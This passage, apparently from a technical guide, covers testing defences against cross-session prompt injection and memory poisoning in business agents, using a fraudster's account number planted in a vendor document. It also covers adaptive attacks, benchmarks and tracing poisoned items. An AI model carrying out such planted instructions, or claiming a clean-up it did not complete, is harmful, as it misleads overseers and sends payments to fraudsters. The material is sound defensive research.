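A joint review requires a company to keep records it might otherwise delete, and those records create their own aggregation risk. One request to an agent may reveal little about an employee, but a year of linked requests could reveal an illness, a job search or a dispute with a manager. Anyone who broke into the stored records would get the combined information that the review was supposed to protect.

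Keeping less than the full text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Park and colleagues propose storing compact fingerprints of recent sessions instead of prompts, and deleting the fingerprints of harmless sessions first. They warn that even fingerprints can capture a person's writing habits, so access should be restricted. To track lineage, a company could keep links, dates and categories longer than the text they refer to. A reviewer could then check for listed combinations but might be unable to read the old notes.

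Wu and Gong use yes-or-no answers to let departments check each other's restrictions without sharing files. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. Wu and Gong acknowledge that repeated questions could reveal more than their analysis covers, and suggest limiting how often a system may ask.

Linking sessions also depends on knowing who is behind them. If an attacker uses five accounts, each account's history may look clean. Linking accounts by writing style or behaviour could expose the attacker, but it could also connect two innocent people who write alike, or identify an employee who had a good reason to use a separate account.

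The problem is harder when the pieces are with different providers. Anthropic notes that it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. Sandhu raised a similar problem in 1992: a user who had already seen confidential files in another system should start in the new one with a label that reflects those files. Setting that label correctly depends on someone disclosing the earlier access, which an attacker won't do.

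Park and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for comparing records across organisations without revealing them, but they didn't test any. They also mention an existing system that shares disguised fingerprints of malicious prompts between services. It covers only prompts that a service has flagged, so it would miss an attack in which no prompt was flagged.

The problem is easier to manage inside one company. The purchasing team could send all its agents' outgoing messages through a single gateway, whichever model or employee account produced them. The gateway could keep one history for each recipient, which would show that the cleaning firm already had two of the three facts about the warehouse.

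## Testing the defence and cleaning up after a bad source

A purchasing team that has installed lineage records and a gate can run a harmless test across two sessions to check whether they work together. Without this test, the software may label the clerk's note correctly but lose the label when an agent copies the note into a table, and nobody would notice until a payment went out.

### A two-session test

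The test uses a marker, a harmless detail that appears nowhere else in the company's files. A made-up account number works well for the vendor case because an agent has to copy it exactly. The document needs no hidden instruction.

1. Build a legitimate task in two parts. In session 1, a clerk asks the agent to read a vendor's document and save whatever will be useful. In session 2, the clerk asks it to settle an invoice. Connect the agent to imitation mail and payment services, and keep their logs where the agent can't reach them.
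2. Run both parts with clean material and the defence off. Check that the agent finishes the work and that session 2 really uses the file from session 1. If not, revise the task and run it again, as Liao and colleagues did when they built SkillRelayBench.
3. Restore the original workspace, put the marker in the vendor's document and run session 1 with the defence on. Compare the workspace before and after to find every file that now contains the marker.
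4. Check the lineage record of each of those files. It should list the vendor's document as a source and include an external label.
5. Clear the conversation and start a new agent instance, but keep the workspace.
6. Make the ordinary request for session 2. Log whether the agent loads the note, whether the label is still attached, what payment the agent requests, and whether the gate acts before the payment service receives anything.
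7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with the defence off, to find out what the agent does without it.

A longer version of the test should add sessions in which the agent turns its notes into a table and then the table into a report, because some labels in Ouyang and Hou's scripted chains disappeared only after several rewrites.

Saving a copy of the workspace after session 1 also helps. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts two tests from copies of the same saved state, one for later harm and one for clean-up, so that neither affects the other.

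### Legitimate work that reuses outside content

A gate that blocks everything would pass the test so far. The team therefore needs harmless tasks that use outside content, such as these:

- The agent answers a question about the vendor's delivery terms.
- It quotes those terms in an internal report.
- It pays an approved supplier while an unrelated outside document is in its context window.
- It pays the vendor's new account after an employee has confirmed the number by phone.

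The last task can use the same account number as the payment the gate should block, so that only the confirmation differs. If the gate allows both payments or blocks both, it isn't using the confirmation record.

The choice of harmless tasks can decide the result of a test. Ouyang and Hou's whole-context rule blocked all 13 of their mixed tasks but allowed all four of their simpler harmless ones. A team that ran only those four would have concluded that the rule doesn't block harmless work.

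### Which rates to report

Suppose the team runs the marked version 100 times. The agent saves the account number in 80 runs and later tries to pay it in all of them. The label survives in 72 of those runs, and the gate stops 70 of the 72 payments. The other two go through, as do the eight unlabelled payments, so the overall failure rate is 10%. Lost labels cause eight of the ten failures, so a better gate could prevent at most two.

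To make such problems visible, the team should report:

- how often the agent saves the marker
- how often a saved marker still has the right label in session 2
- how often the gate stops a labelled payment it should stop
- how often the harmful result occurs, as a share of all runs
- how often the agent completes legitimate tasks, and how often the gate blocks them or sends them to a person
- how many runs crash or time out

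Measuring only task completion would miss all ten failures, because the clerk asked for a payment and the agent made one. More than half of the SkillRelayBench runs likewise completed the task but caused harm.

Crashes need to be reported separately because they can make a defence look effective. In both SkillRelayBench and CarryoverBench, the benchmark from Xu and colleagues, a run that times out doesn't count as a successful attack. A defence that made the agent crash would therefore lower the attack rate, and the problem would show only as a drop in completed tasks.

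### What existing benchmarks leave out

Many benchmarks cover only one session, so testing the defence may mean building a new test, even though running a well-known benchmark would be easier. Ouyang and Hou wrote a program that searched all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo version 1.2.1 for a series of prompts, separate sessions or lasting memory. It found none, so a perfect AgentDojo score is no evidence that a label survives into the next session. They kept the program as an automatic check that will fail if a later version adds any of these features.

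Yang and colleagues have since partly filled this gap with MemoryDojo, which chains AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. It counts harm only after the session in which the outside text arrives, so an immediate reaction to that text doesn't inflate the result. It also compares memory snapshots to distinguish the original bad entry from copies the agent writes later.

MemoryDojo measures how bad content spreads through different memory systems, but not whether a lineage label stays attached to that content. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete provenance chain. For now, a team that wants to test its labels has to build at least part of the test itself.

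### Who decides whether the test failed

In the marker test, a few lines of code can check whether the payment service received the made-up account number. Xu and colleagues chose rule-based checks for CarryoverBench partly because a model judge has to read the attacker's text and could be manipulated by it. A model's verdict can also change with the wording of its prompt. But rules miss what they don't describe. The CarryoverBench checker looks for an attacker's address in fields such as the recipient, so it can miss sensitive data that the agent copies into the body of a message.

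Deciding whether a report repeats a false claim in new words takes a person or a model judge, because rules do it poorly. The team should measure the judge's errors before relying on it. In MemSecBench, the model judge agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of 500 sampled verdicts. Chen and colleagues give only overall agreement, so it is unclear whether the judge more often misses harm or reports harm that didn't happen. If it wrongly reported harm in 9% of safe runs, a perfect defence would appear to fail 9% of the time.

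### Scripted agents and live models

The team can run the test with a live model or with a script that takes the same actions every time. Ouyang and Hou reran their scripted tests 1,000 times and got identical results. This consistency makes it easy to notice when a code change breaks the defence, but the 1,000 runs provide no more information about real agents than one run does.

Tests on live models have a different problem, because the model may resist an attack even without the defence. Ouyang and Hou ran each of their nine combinations of attack and defence once with GPT-5.3-Codex. No attack succeeded, even with the defence off, because the user's request was unrelated to what the attacker wanted. A team that had tested only the defended agent would have wrongly credited the defence with stopping the attacks. If the undefended runs cause no harm, the team should make the session 2 request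 more relevant to the marker before drawing any conclusion.

The two methods work well together. Scripted tests use few enough resources to run after every code change, while live tests make sense before launch and whenever the company changes its model.

### How little zero failures prove

Live runs take time and money, so a team may be tempted to stop after a few successes. If a defence has no failures in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true failure rate, is

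z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96

The interval includes a true failure rate p if the observed rate, which is zero here, is within z standard errors of it:

p ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives np ≤ z²(1 − p), which rearranges to the bound above.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

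A defence that succeeds in all six test runs could therefore still fail more than a third of the time. The same bound applies to overblocking, so a gate that allows all four harmless tasks in a test could still block up to 49% of such tasks.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the runs resemble each other. Twenty runs of one vendor task provide a lot of evidence about that task but little about the rest of the purchasing team's work. Xu and colleagues account for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks and calculating how much the result varies between them.

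### A tester who knows the defence

Many test runs also prove little if the attacks were designed for other defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that researchers often reuse fixed sets of prompts that worked on older models, which can make building a strong defence look easier than it is.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo with a small Qwen model. Averaged across several defences, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time, compared with 41.8% when the attacker could observe the results and revise the attack. Yang and colleagues found that tailoring planted text to an agent's memory system also raised attack success, by roughly 2% to 31%.

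The company should therefore give one tester full knowledge of the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a workable definition of full knowledge, in which the tester knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but cannot access the model's weights. For lineage tagging, this tester should focus on places where a label could disappear, such as file exports, messages between agents and long chains of summaries. A harmless marker is enough for these tests too.

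The report should state how many attempts the tester had. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget.

### Following a bad source forward

Suppose the company learns in December that someone altered the vendor's document before the clerk received it, and that the account number belongs to a fraudster. By then, the agents have produced seven other items that depend on the document:

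| Item | Made from | Link in the lineage record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor's document | Outside source | None needed |
| 2. Purchasing agent's note | Item 1 | Yes |
| 3. Delivery calendar | Item 1 | Yes |
| 4. Payment table | Item 2 and the approved supplier list | Yes |
| 5. Spending forecast | Item 4 and the invoice database | Yes |
| 6. Scheduled payment task | Item 4 | Yes |
| 7. Finance agent's note | Item 4 | Missing |
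| 8. Draft payment for January | Item 7 | Yes |

Before investigating, the team should pause scheduled tasks and outgoing payments, because the purchasing agent checks its task file every 30 minutes. The team can then trace the damage by listing the document, adding everything made from it, and repeating this for each new item until a round adds nothing. The first round adds the purchasing agent's note and the delivery calendar. The second adds the payment table, the third adds the forecast and the scheduled task, and the fourth adds nothing, so the search ends.

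The search finds five of the seven affected items but misses the finance agent's note and the draft payment. The purchasing agent had sent the payment table to the finance agent in a message, and the software saved the text without the header identifying the sender. The finance agent then made its note from that file. Because the header is missing, the search never reaches the note, so it also misses the draft payment linked to it, which is the item most likely to lose the company money.

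Two further searches could find the overlooked note and draft payment. The team can search for the fraudulent account number everywhere the agents store content. This should find both items because a payment needs the exact number. It would be less reliable if the altered passage were a claim about approval rules, because an agent could paraphrase it. The team can also list everything with an unknown source that the agents wrote after reading the document on 2 November. That list would include the finance agent's note, and the team could follow the intact link from the note to the draft payment.

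The search should also follow links whose influence scores were too low to affect the gate's decision. This will bring in some harmless items, such as a forecast that never used the account number, but checking a forecast unnecessarily is much less serious than overlooking a payment.

### Quarantine and rebuilding

The affected items should go into quarantine, where investigators can read them but agents can't. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence and could remove useful information. The purchasing agent's note, for example, may contain correct delivery terms next to the false account number.

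*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, includes a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries. The score measures how well a method removes bad entries, keeps good ones and prevents the bad ones from returning, so doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Provenance for each entry helped most, while a set of content filters scored only 0.036. But when a false instruction was embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory, every automatic method that avoided wiping the memory failed. *memorywire* sends such entries to a person for review.

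*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that bad content can return from summaries, search indexes and copies after an apparent clean-up. As well as quarantining the files, the team should therefore rebuild the document search index and end any running session that has already loaded an affected item.

Rebuilding has to follow the order of the links, so that agents recreate each item from clean sources. The team first gets a new copy of the document from the vendor, using contact details it already had, and confirms the account by phone. The purchasing agent can then write a new note and calendar, then the payment table, and finally the forecast and scheduled task. It should start from the clean sources, because correcting the old versions would bring the false number back into its context window. The finance agent's note and the draft payment need the same treatment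 once the team has found them.

Rosen and Rosen tested this kind of selective rebuilding on a policy memo with several supporting files. When they changed material that the memo didn't depend on, their system left the memo untouched in all three runs, while ordinary agents rewrote it every time and usually added irrelevant material. When they changed a supporting file that the memo did depend on, every system updated the memo correctly, but the ordinary agents left it partly inconsistent with the supporting files. The sample is very small, and only Rosen and Rosen's system received the record of dependencies. Still, the second result is a good reason to check the whole workspace, not just the final document.

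### Checking the clean-up

An agent's statement that it has removed the bad content is not enough evidence that it did. Chen and colleagues compare the stored memory before and after a repair, and count the repair as successful only if the bad content is gone or harmless and all the required legitimate memories remain. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, agents met this standard in 56.1% of the cases where the attacker's content had entered memory.

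Deletion works better when someone knows exactly what to delete. *MemPoison* (2026) removed the known bad entry and repeated the memory search, which restored normal behaviour in over 90% of the cases it examined. A company has to find the entry first, and whether it can depends largely on how complete its lineage records are.

The team can reuse its two-session test to check the repair. It should start a fresh session, ask the agent to pay the vendor in the imitation payment service, and see whether the fraudulent account reappears. The test is worth repeating after a week of normal work, because if the finance agent's note were still in use, the purchasing agent could copy the fraudulent account number from it into the new payment table. The new record would not lead back to the altered document.

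The company should also keep a record of what it removed, when and why, and what replaced each item. MemLineage's log allows this without keeping the bad text, because it stores only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature. The company should add the fraudulent account number to a list that the payment gate checks, so that the gate could still stop the January payment even if every search had missed the finance agent's note.
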